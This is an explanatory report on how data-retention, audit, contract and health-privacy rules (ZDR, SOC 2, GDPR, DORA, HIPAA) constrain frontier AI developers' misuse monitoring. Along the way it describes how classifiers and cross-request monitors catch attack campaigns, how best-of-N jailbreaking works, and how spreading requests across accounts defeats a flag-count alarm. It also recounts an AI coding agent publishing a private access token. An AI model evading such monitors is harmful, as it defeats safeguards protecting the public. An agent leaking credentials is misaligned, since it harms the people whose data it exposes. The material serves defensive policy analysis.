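# How enterprise procurement and compliance rules shape safety monitoring of frontier AI models

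## What safety monitoring needs to keep, and who can forbid it

Safety monitoring of an AI model means watching how people use it after release, both to catch users who use it for cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud and to notice when the model itself acts outside its instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, do this partly by keeping and later examining what customers typed and what the model answered. Their customers include banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies, which have their own rules about what a supplier may keep, who may read it and where it may go. These rules exist to protect patients, clients and official secrets, but they also determine how much misuse a developer can see.

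The developer made the model, the host runs it on its own computers, and the customer buys access. The developer and host can be the same company, as when a customer buys directly from OpenAI.

### One request, from customer to developer

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks a model to summarise an accident report. The insurer's software sends the report to the host, the company that runs the model, and the host returns the summary. Whether the model's developer also receives the report depends on where the insurer bought access. If it bought directly from OpenAI, the report goes to OpenAI. If it bought an OpenAI model through Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, the report goes to Microsoft, which commits to keeping prompts and outputs unavailable to OpenAI. Bedrock, the equivalent service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs each developer's models in accounts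 that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. On Foundry and Bedrock, the host does the monitoring unless it agrees to pass data to the developer.

The first check happens during the request. A real-time classifier scores the prompt and the answer, and the host can block the exchange if the score is too high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors as standard for frontier models. Some read the text, while others read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each word. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that an activation monitor built at Reflection AI slowed output by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra chip. Both kinds of classifier need the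 material only while the request lasts, so they can run under even the strictest promise not to store anything. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company has temporarily granted such a promise to some users of its newest models, and its real-time classifiers still check all of their traffic.

A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect misuse that shows only when requests are compared. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations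 of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Real attackers have also split their operations across many requests.

Cross-request monitoring, the automated analysis of many requests together, requires a host to store some data, but not necessarily the full text of every request. The host can keep classifier scores or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about and let a program group similar requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that kept scores, embeddings and a small buffer of suspicious transcripts. In simulated traffic, it caught more attack campaigns than a monitor that judged each conversation alone, at the same rate of false alarms.

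According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days. Buyers can accept the narrower log more easily, but it omits most of a campaign whose individual requests mostly look innocent, which is the kind of campaign where logs matter most.

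Human review requires more than either kind of automated check, because a person needs readable text some time after the request. Microsoft keeps this text in a separate store in each region and divides it by customer. Its reviewers are employees who can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it request by request from secured workstations, after a team manager approves. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there. Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read the text and records every access in a log that they cannot alter.

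Microsoft also lets approved customers switch off the storage and human review while automated checks continue. It warns that detection may then be "less accurate". If the automated checks find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on.

### An illustrative example: counting flags

A hypothetical example shows why stored data and human readers both come up so often in safety monitoring. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless requests and 6% of the requests in a harmful campaign. The gap is small because each request in a well-disguised campaign looks nearly ordinary. Acting on a single flag would be unworkable at these rates, because a harmless account that sends 200 requests has a 98% chance of being flagged at least once.

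Counting works much better. Over 200 requests the harmless account collects about 4 flags on average (200 × 0.02) and the campaign about 12 (200 × 0.06). Let the host raise an alarm at 10 flags. If each flag is independent of the others, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often a rare event occurs when only its average is known. With λ for the average, the chance of an alarm is

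P(10 or more flags) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to 9.

The alarm catches about 76% of campaigns (λ = 12) and wrongly flags about 0.8% of harmless accounts (λ = 4), or about 80 in every 10,000.

To get this result, the host only had to store a running count of flags for each account. It could have deleted every prompt and answer immediately. Stored scores can therefore sometimes replace stored text, and at least one developer already relies on this. When Anthropic has agreed not to store a customer's inputs and outputs, it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But an attacker can avoid triggering the alarm by spreading the same 200 requests over 20 accounts, because each account then draws an average of only 0.6 flags. Linking those accounts requires more detailed data than a count.

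The other difficulty is the 80 false alarms. If 10 campaigns are running alongside the 10,000 harmless accounts, the alarm catches seven or eight of them but lists nearly 90 accounts in total, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. Waiting for 13 flags instead would cut the false alarms to about 3 in 10,000, but it would catch only 42% of campaigns. A host unwilling to miss that many can't use the tally to separate the guilty accounts from the innocent ones, so a person or an automated system has to look at what the customers asked.

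Assuming that flags are independent makes the method look better than it is, because requests from one account resemble each other and so their flags cluster. A firm that legally tests its clients' networks for weaknesses might draw flags at the campaign's rate every working day. If 500 of the 10,000 harmless accounts did this work and drew flags on 6% of their requests, about 380 of those 500 would set off the 10-flag alarm.

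Published classifiers do far better than 6% on obviously harmful material. Alfano and colleagues' classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages in their test set, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's classifiers at a setting that refused only 0.1% of ordinary chat. The 6% represents performance on a campaign split into pieces that each look harmless, which neither of these figures measures.

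### Five things a rule can restrict

A buyer's rules on handling information can interfere with safety monitoring even if they don't mention it. They can restrict whether a supplier stores content, how long the supplier keeps it, who reads it, which company or country receives it, and what the supplier uses it for.

The most important distinction is between storing data and using it. A supplier that promises not to train on a customer's data can still store a full copy. OpenAI's published table of API functions lists "No" for training and "30 days" for abuse-monitoring retention, and those logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. If a company assures its clients only that the AI does not learn from their files, the clients still don't know whether a copy exists.

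The stronger promise is not to store data at all, which buyers know as zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI states in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. This promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them, and Anthropic reserves the right to store content where needed to comply with law or combat misuse.

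Time limits can differ for text and for classifier scores. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API content within 30 days, but if its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. A buyer who negotiates over "30 days" may be considering only one of these three limits.

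AWS offers several of these distinctions as settings. AWS's *Data retention* describes one mode that forbids any durable copy, a second that lets AWS keep data when the model requires it, and a third that also lets AWS staff read the data. A customer can therefore accept storage without letting staff read what is stored. If the customer's setting is stricter than a model allows, Bedrock blocks the request, and the customer has to relax the setting or do without the model.

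In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 required customers to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that data from every earlier model had stayed inside AWS. By November, AWS was keeping the data for the same 30 days and reviewing it itself.

Requirements to store data in a particular country can reduce safety monitoring by limiting what is logged. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan or Canada must first get approval for one of two controls, both of which keep the customer's prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs.

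The consequences for the three kinds of monitoring are uneven:

| What the rule restricts | Real-time classifier | Cross-request monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing content | Still works | Works only on scores or other derived data, if the rule spares them | Impossible, unless the customer kept a copy |
| How long | Still works | Misses campaigns slower than the time limit | Must finish before deletion |
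| Who reads it | Still works | Still works if fully automated | Open only to the readers the rule permits |
| Which company or country receives it | Works wherever the model runs | Each company sees only its own share of the traffic | Reviewers must work for the right company, in the right place |
| Use for training | Still works | Still works | Still works |

A ban on training therefore barely affects safety monitoring, while a ban on storage prevents most of it. A ban on outside readers has an effect between the two, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic are both building automated monitoring that runs on logs the customer holds.

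### Statute, certification, contract and habit

AWS tells organisations that need zero retention "for compliance reasons" to contact their account manager. That phrase can cover four quite different things.

A statute applies regardless of what the parties agree among themselves. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a particular contract before a supplier may handle identifiable patient data for a hospital. Statutes can also require disclosure, as the duty to report child abuse images does.

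Certification covers only the systems that an outside assessor has examined against a standard, and buyers then purchase only what the assessor covered. Approval under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services, covers a defined set of systems and data flows. A new store of prompts outside that set is not approved, even if no statute forbids it.

A buyer's contracts with its own customers can limit what an AI developer gets to review, even though the developer didn't sign them. For example, a software company that has promised its clients confidentiality can't hand their documents to the developer's reviewers. Microsoft allows for this by offering reduced monitoring to customers who "don't have the right" to permit storage and human review. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic relays a related complaint that when a buyer adds another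 company that holds data, it must notify all of its own customers and amend their contracts.

The last source is habit. When Anthropic announced its retention rule, it predicted in a risk report quoted by Axios that the decision would be unpopular with customers "who have come to expect zero retention". That expectation is not itself an obligation, but it may have begun as one, years earlier and for a different product, and remained as a line in a purchasing questionnaire.

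It matters which of the four applies, because different people can change each one. Only a legislature can amend a statute, while a certifying body can revise its own standard and two companies can renegotiate their contract. A better explanation or a better model may change a habit. Buyers and sellers seldom say which of the four they mean. Anthropic writes in a product announcement that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to use models with data retention, but it does not say which customers were stopped by a law and which simply preferred not to use them.

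Anyone can find these constraints in help pages, cloud manuals and contract terms, but they seldom appear in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will keep dangerous capabilities under control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It counts usage monitoring among the safeguards a framework should specify. The median score was 18%, and the paper found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A promise to monitor usage has the same problem if it leaves out how many customers have opted out of logging.

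There are exceptions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to monitoring and incident response "in compliance with existing law and contractual agreements", which implies that contracts can limit monitoring but doesn't name any agreement. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it reported completing an internal study of how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, one of the goals on its safety roadmap. Its 30-day rule took effect on June 9.

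## Vendor risk reviews and the promise of zero data retention

Before a bank or law firm buys access to an AI model, its staff review the supplier's security, privacy and legal terms, and they repeat this vendor risk review at renewal. Suppose a bank wants a model to summarise loan files. Its security team sends the supplier a questionnaire and collects audit reports and certificates. Its privacy lawyers negotiate a data processing agreement and read the list of other companies that will handle the data, and then the legal department signs off. Data retention comes up at nearly every step, but the reviewers seldom have a reason to ask whether the supplier would notice somebody using the model to plan a cyberattack.

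### The questionnaire

The bank will probably start from a standard form. One is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), which the membership organisation Shared Assessments updates every year and sells in a long and a short version. Another is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers for free. Version 4 of the CAIQ has 261 yes-or-no questions. Many suppliers post their answers in a public registry, so the bank may not need to send a questionnaire.

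One CAIQ question covers whether the supplier's storage and deletion practices follow business requirements and the law. A supplier that deletes prompts at once and one that keeps them for two years can both truthfully answer yes. Human review falls under general questions about which employees can reach customer data and who approves their access. The questions on monitoring concern intruders in the supplier's own systems. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* uses "monitoring" in the same sense, describing a security team on call around the clock. A supplier could do all of this well and still be unable to notice that a customer was writing malware with its model.

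In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance added an AI version, the AI-CAIQ, which accompanies a catalogue of 243 controls against threats such as data poisoning, model theft and the disclosure of sensitive data. These threats mostly endanger the buyer or the supplier. The bank's reviewers are there to protect the bank, not other people who might be harmed by a criminal using the same model from another account.

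Buyers also write their own questions. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the American AI consultancy Convective, recommends five, covering who qualifies for zero data retention, where safety monitoring runs, what the supplier keeps, what the law makes it keep, and who holds the encryption keys or is further down the supply chain. On monitoring, it advises buyers to find out whether the monitor's output contains the customer's content or only a category of misuse. This treats monitoring as a possible leak, and none of the five questions covers whether it catches anyone misusing the model.

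Suppliers provide the answers in a vendor risk review themselves, whatever form the review takes. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, buyers may lack the contractual leverage or technical visibility to check suppliers further up the chain, so they often trust them without checking.

### What auditors test

The bank asks for a SOC 2 report as independent evidence. In it, an accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report, which careful buyers want, covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Every report must cover security, but the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The specific criteria on retention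 and disposal are in the confidentiality and privacy categories.

Those criteria don't specify how long a supplier may keep data. Criterion C1.2 has the supplier dispose of confidential information in line with its own confidentiality objectives, and P4.2 likewise ties the retention of personal information to the supplier's objectives. Those objectives include its commitments to customers. If the supplier promises to delete data after 30 days, the auditor checks that it does, and if it promises to store nothing, the auditor can check that instead. SOC 2 can therefore make a ZDR promise more credible, but a supplier can pass without making one. The criteria also allow human review, provided the supplier restricts and approves access as it has described.

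Criterion CC7.2 covers monitoring a supplier's systems for anomalies that might indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors affecting the supplier's objectives. A developer could bring misuse detection into the audit by making it one of its stated commitments, but the criteria don't require this.

ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, works similarly. A certificate means that an outside body has found that the organisation has a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including one on deleting information that is no longer required and another on producing, storing, protecting and analysing logs. A developer that needs 30 days of prompts to find slow attack campaigns can argue that the deletion control allows it to keep them that long.

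ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Its scope includes assessing an AI system's effects on people and society, managing its data and monitoring it in operation. Control A.6.2.8 has the organisation decide when to keep event logs, which must at least cover the time the system is in use. This is a better basis for safety logging than anything in SOC 2, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that certification demands zero retention. But the control doesn't require the log to contain prompts, set how long the company keeps it, or require anyone to search it for misuse. A company can also omit a listed control if it justifies doing so. The auditor examines how the company manages AI, not how many attack campaigns its monitoring would catch.

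A reviewer who rejects a 30-day log "because of SOC 2" or "for ISO" is applying the buyer's own policy. However, if a bank has promised its clients that no supplier will store their data, and included that promise in the scope of its audit, a supplier's log could put the bank in breach. That obligation comes from the promise, which the bank can renegotiate.

Suppliers keep much of this evidence in an online library for reviewers. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* directs reviewers to the company's Trust Center for certifications, data policies and a list of sub-processors, the other companies that handle customers' personal data for Anthropic. Anthropic also advertises that a customer can adopt its coding and office products under a single procurement and security review. This saves work, but a later change to retention can then reopen a review that covers several products.

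### The contract and the regulators behind it

If the loan files contain personal data covered by EU law, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data processing agreement. The supplier must act only on the bank's documented instructions and bind the people who handle the data to confidentiality. When the service ends, the supplier must delete or return the data, as the bank chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. While the service is running, the GDPR allows storage for as long as the purpose requires, which can include keeping logs for 30 days.

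It is harder to settle whose purpose the log serves. A developer that compares prompts across all its customers to find attackers does something no single customer asked for. Under Article 28, a supplier that sets its own purposes takes on the legal duties of a controller, the party responsible for justifying the processing. The lawyers can write misuse monitoring into the bank's instructions, or the developer can accept the controller's role for that part of the work. Both options take negotiation. ZDR avoids much of it, which helps explain why it appeals to privacy lawyers who are short of time.

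The list of sub-processors gives the bank some control over where its data goes next, because under the GDPR the supplier needs the bank's authorisation to use them. If that authorisation is general, the supplier must tell the bank about changes and let it object. Sending logs to a new company for safety analysis could therefore reopen discussions with the bank, even if the retention period stayed the same.

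In June 2023 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' third-party relationships. The guidance is not legally binding, but bank examiners draw on it. It advises banks to specify in the contract who retains which information, to secure audit rights, and to address subcontractors and regulators' access. It also suggests barring the supplier from using or disclosing the bank's information except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. A cautious lawyer might doubt that catching other customers' misuse is "necessary" to provide a service such as summarising loan files, but the parties can settle this by describing the monitoring in the contract. The guidance does not call for zero retention. It advises a bank with little bargaining power to understand the resulting risks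 and decide whether to accept them.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is binding. Under Article 30, a financial firm's contracts for digital services must require the supplier to name the regions or countries where it processes and stores data and to give notice before changing them. The supplier must also protect the data's confidentiality, return the data if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends, and help when an incident affects the service. For critical or important functions, the firm and its supervisors also need rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The terms on storing and returning data make sense only if the supplier may hold some. Like the American guidance, DORA does not require contracts to address misuse of the supplier's service by other customers.

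At a law firm, the final sign-off depends on professional secrecy. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to understand how a generative AI tool will use client information, and to get the client's informed consent before entering that information into a tool that learns from user input. It does not generally require zero data retention. A client can still forbid any outside storage in its instructions to the firm, which gives the firm a contractual reason to refuse a safety log that its professional rules might have allowed.

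### What a zero-retention customer gets

OpenAI can keep its standard abuse-monitoring logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or others from harm. Customers who want zero data retention apply through the sales team and need OpenAI's approval. They accept additional requirements and take responsibility for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies, which moves part of the work of preventing misuse to the customer.

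Approved customers can choose between ZDR and a lighter control called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the same content out of the logs. Only ZDR also overrides the setting that lets a customer save responses on OpenAI's servers for later use. Neither covers everything that OpenAI stores to make its features work, which it calls application state:

| OpenAI feature | Application state stored by default | Eligible for ZDR |
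|---|---|---|
| Responses, the general interface for prompts and answers | 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| Embeddings | None | Yes |
| Saved conversations | Until deleted | No |
| Uploaded files and searchable document stores | Until deleted | No |
| Batches of queued requests | Until deleted | No |
| Fine-tuning, which adapts a model to the customer's examples | Until deleted | No |
| Hosted agents | Until deleted | No |

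If the bank uploads its loan files so that the model can search them, OpenAI stores them until somebody deletes them, even with ZDR switched on. For these features, ZDR keeps the content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but doesn't remove it from OpenAI's servers, which is close to the opposite of what either side would want.

Features eligible for zero data retention have smaller exceptions. Background requests leave a copy on disk for about ten minutes, and encrypted data from the model's calculations can stay on the processing machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's retention terms apply.

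OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. It may impose a variant called Safety Retention where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, which lets it store the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. This is much narrower than Anthropic's decision in June to end ZDR for Claude Fable 5 altogether, but a buyer whose policy forbids any retention would have to refuse both.

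Microsoft's option to switch off storage and human review on Azure, its cloud, is also called modified abuse monitoring. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can confirm the change by checking that the technical description of their Azure resource shows an attribute called ContentLogging with the value "false". A reviewer can save that as evidence, which is more than most questionnaire answers provide. It confirms the setting but can't prove that no copy of the data exists elsewhere.

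### Why buyers want it

The simplest argument for ZDR is that attackers can't steal logs that were never kept. If the bank sends 10,000 requests a day, an attacker who copies a 30-day log gets 300,000 of them. With no stored requests to copy, the attacker gets only those that pass through the system during the break-in.

A similar incident happened in 2026 at Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Dragos* that an AI coding agent working on a public software project published an access token for a private data store. Intruders used the token to download stored samples of prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, and searched them for passwords and keys. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites IBM's 2025 estimate that the average US data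 breach costs $10.22 million. That average covers all kinds of breaches, so it helps explain why buyers worry but doesn't measure the added risk of keeping a prompt log.

Buyers also want zero data retention (ZDR) because of promises they have made to their own clients. OpenAI reports that mandatory retention conflicts with such commitments at many organisations. ZDR is also easy to explain. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the promise as "we don't have your data". A law firm can repeat that to a client without describing review procedures, approved readers or deletion schedules.

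The third argument is that a court can't order a company to preserve data it never kept. Events in 2025 strengthened this argument. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May a magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, whose data OpenAI would normally have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were also unaffected, but only because the court left them out of the order. OpenAI did store their chats, and a later court could order it to preserve them.

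District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. In October the court ended the general duty to preserve new chats, with effect from 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed that decision in January 2026. The sample did not include API customers' prompts, but a bank's lawyer could still reasonably conclude that a court order can extend a vendor's 30-day retention period.

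### The Dragos canary study

All of these arguments assume that ZDR works as promised. HD Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, tested part of that assumption between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on two million prompts that the team seeded with canary tokens, secrets planted so that any use of them shows that someone has read the prompt.

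KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes test prompts that each carried their own web links and credentials, including working AWS keys to empty accounts that recorded every login attempt. Because each secret appeared in only one request, the team could trace its use to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting. To map the route each request took, the researchers included an image link that exposed the address of any system that fetched it. They also sent slightly faulty requests, so that each intermediary wrapped the next one's error message in its own. They traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred passed through a system they could not identify.

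Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosts. In the largest case, they took every request that the team sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tested some of them within hours. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it reached the host, where no retention setting could have helped. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." None of the three hosts knew of the theft until Dragos told them, so each could have given honest but wrong answers to a bank's questionnaire.

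Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller wins each request, some sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them. A Chinese AI lab's systems fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention.

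Dragos's post did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos later identified MiniMax as a company that had exposed the data of users who had opted out of retention. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included some marked ZDR. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and network addresses, and it has deleted the links and disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

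One of Dragos's observations tests that account. Twenty-four days after a prompt went to the lab, its secret link appeared in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters. KBY Technologies concludes that somebody was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the lab was MiniMax, a stored list of links would explain the episode just as well. Either way, somebody had kept customer content for more than three weeks, and even a link can be confidential.

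*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) sums up the research as showing that zero data retention (ZDR) "did not hold". That is fair for the Chinese lab's traffic but too broad for ZDR in general. The two-thirds figure comes from one lab and mixes ZDR requests with others marked only "no data collection". The theft of a ZDR request in transit also doesn't show that the host broke its promise to store nothing. Many of the failures involved routers and resellers, where each company must pass on the customer's flag and the next must respect it. A bank with a ZDR contract directly with OpenAI or Microsoft has to trust fewer companies, and the study did not measure how well providers honor such contracts.

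The study has already led one seller to change its checks. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reported that the company, which routes requests to many hosts, had dropped three of them and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each consisting of one model at one host. Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter will require validation before restoring any of them, and is adapting the canary method to run continuously. Such tests can expose a host if its staff, systems or intruders follow a link or use a key found in a prompt, but they would miss a host that stored every prompt and did neither.

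## HIPAA agreements and health data

A hospital has a better legal argument than a bank for refusing to let an AI developer store its data. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates identifiable health information, which it calls protected health information (PHI). The department's Privacy Rule limits who may use PHI and for what, and its Security Rule sets out how organisations must protect electronic copies. These rules don't require zero data retention (ZDR). Buyers sometimes assume they do because, until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic let API customers send them PHI only under ZDR.

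### Who needs an agreement

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. The hospital is a covered entity, as are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and most other healthcare providers that file insurance claims electronically. The developer becomes the hospital's business associate, a term the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) applies to anyone who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information (PHI) on a covered entity's behalf for a regulated activity such as claims processing or data analysis. Before sending any PHI, the hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the developer.

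Zero data retention doesn't remove the need for a business associate agreement, because a developer that stores nothing still receives the patient notes. HHS exempts services that only carry information, such as postal services and internet providers, but this exemption doesn't cover a developer whose model has to process the notes to write a letter.

Many hospitals buy from a start-up that builds on a developer's model. The start-up is then the hospital's business associate, and the developer, as the start-up's subcontractor, is one too. Each pair needs its own business associate agreement (BAA), and the start-up can't let the developer do more with the data than the hospital lets the start-up do. If the hospital's BAA bars storage by subcontractors, the start-up can't agree to the developer keeping logs for 30 days, even where HIPAA would allow it.

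### What the agreement must contain

Section 164.504(e) of the regulations lists the terms a BAA must include. The BAA must state how the supplier may use and disclose PHI. It can't authorise anything that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it, with two exceptions: the supplier's own management and administration, and combining several covered entities' data to analyse their operations.

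The supplier must promise to use PHI only as the contract permits or the law requires, to safeguard it, to report breaches and unauthorised uses, and to hold subcontractors to the same terms. It must help the hospital respond when patients ask to see or correct their records or to learn who received them, and it must give HHS access to its books and records. The hospital must be able to end the contract if the supplier breaks a material term.

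The only duty to delete on this list applies when the contract ends. The supplier must then return or destroy any PHI it still holds, if feasible. If it isn't, the contract's protections continue, and the supplier may use the data only for the purposes that make deletion infeasible. HIPAA sets no maximum storage period while the service is running, but the parties can agree on one.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a HIPAA arrangement. This could conflict with the deletion clause. If a hospital ended its agreement after a month, Anthropic would presumably have to delete the flagged PHI or explain why it couldn't, for example because an investigation was still open.

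### Storing patient data to look for misuse

A developer that wants to search PHI for misuse needs a purpose that the BAA can lawfully permit. One possibility is to search on the hospital's behalf. The Privacy Rule lets a hospital use PHI without patients' permission for its "health care operations", which include auditing and compliance programmes. A hospital may check whether its staff are using the model to write malware, so it may also hire the developer to check. This reasoning works well for monitoring the hospital's own account but less well for comparing its prompts with other customers' prompts.

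The other possibility is the exception for the supplier's own needs. As reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the rule says a contract may let the supplier use PHI if necessary for its "proper management and administration" or to carry out its legal responsibilities. The regulations don't define that first phrase, so a developer can argue that it includes keeping attackers off the service and enforcing the terms of use, which are ordinary parts of running an online business.

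A hospital's lawyer could object that searching patients' records for signs of a bioweapons project protects the public and has little to do with administering the developer's business. This objection is stronger against a developer that keeps PHI to study new threats or train better classifiers than against one that searches a log to decide which accounts to suspend. A real-time classifier that keeps no history misses attacks spread over many requests, so the lawyer would have a weak case for arguing that such a classifier makes storage unnecessary. The parties can reduce the uncertainty by naming misuse monitoring in the BAA, although HHS could still disagree with their reading.

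The November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* gives OpenAI broad permission to use protected health information, both for the company's proper management and administration and for "exercising its rights under the Agreement". The addendum doesn't mention misuse detection by name, but the second purpose probably includes enforcing OpenAI's usage policies.

Section 164.502(b) requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary, even for a permitted purpose. The developer can't rely on the exemption for disclosures to healthcare providers for treatment, because misuse monitoring isn't treatment. The minimum depends on who or what is reviewing the data. Software looking for misuse spread across many innocent-looking requests may need everything from the past few weeks, while a person investigating one alert needs only the relevant conversations. The rule therefore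 fits a system in which software searches the whole log and a few approved employees open only what it flags.

A hospital could still object that its doctors are unlikely attackers and that their traffic needs less monitoring than everyone else's. The developer's best answer is that if someone steals the hospital's access key, their traffic will appear to come from the hospital. OpenAI's 2024 BAA includes a clause meant to prevent such disputes, in which both sides agree that all the PHI the customer sends is the minimum necessary. The clause leaves open how long OpenAI needs to keep that PHI and how many people need to read it.

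### Removing the patient from the log

HIPAA stops restricting health information once an organisation has de-identified it. Section 164.514 allows two methods. In the first, an expert determines that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. In the second, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email and network addresses, and dates more precise than a year, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. De-identifying PHI counts as using it, so the developer can do it only if the BAA permits it.

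Free text is hard to de-identify reliably, since a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify someone. De-identifying logs can also make them less useful as evidence. Investigators use email addresses, web links and network addresses to connect accounts, and software that removes these can't easily tell a patient's from an attacker's.

Classifier scores pose fewer problems than text. A record that a hospital's account triggered a cyberattack classifier three times on Tuesday identifies the hospital but usually no patient. According to OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), the company keeps classifier types, dates, counts and confidence scores for safety purposes, and defines this metadata to exclude customer content and summaries of it. If the scores indicate persistent or material violations, OpenAI may suspend the customer or terminate the BAA. Embeddings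 are riskier than scores because software can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text from them.

### Reporting a threat

A reviewer might find that someone with a hospital login has been asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen, in conversations that also contain patients' details. Section 164.512(j) lets a covered entity disclose PHI when it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. The recipient must be reasonably able to help prevent or lessen it, as the police might be.

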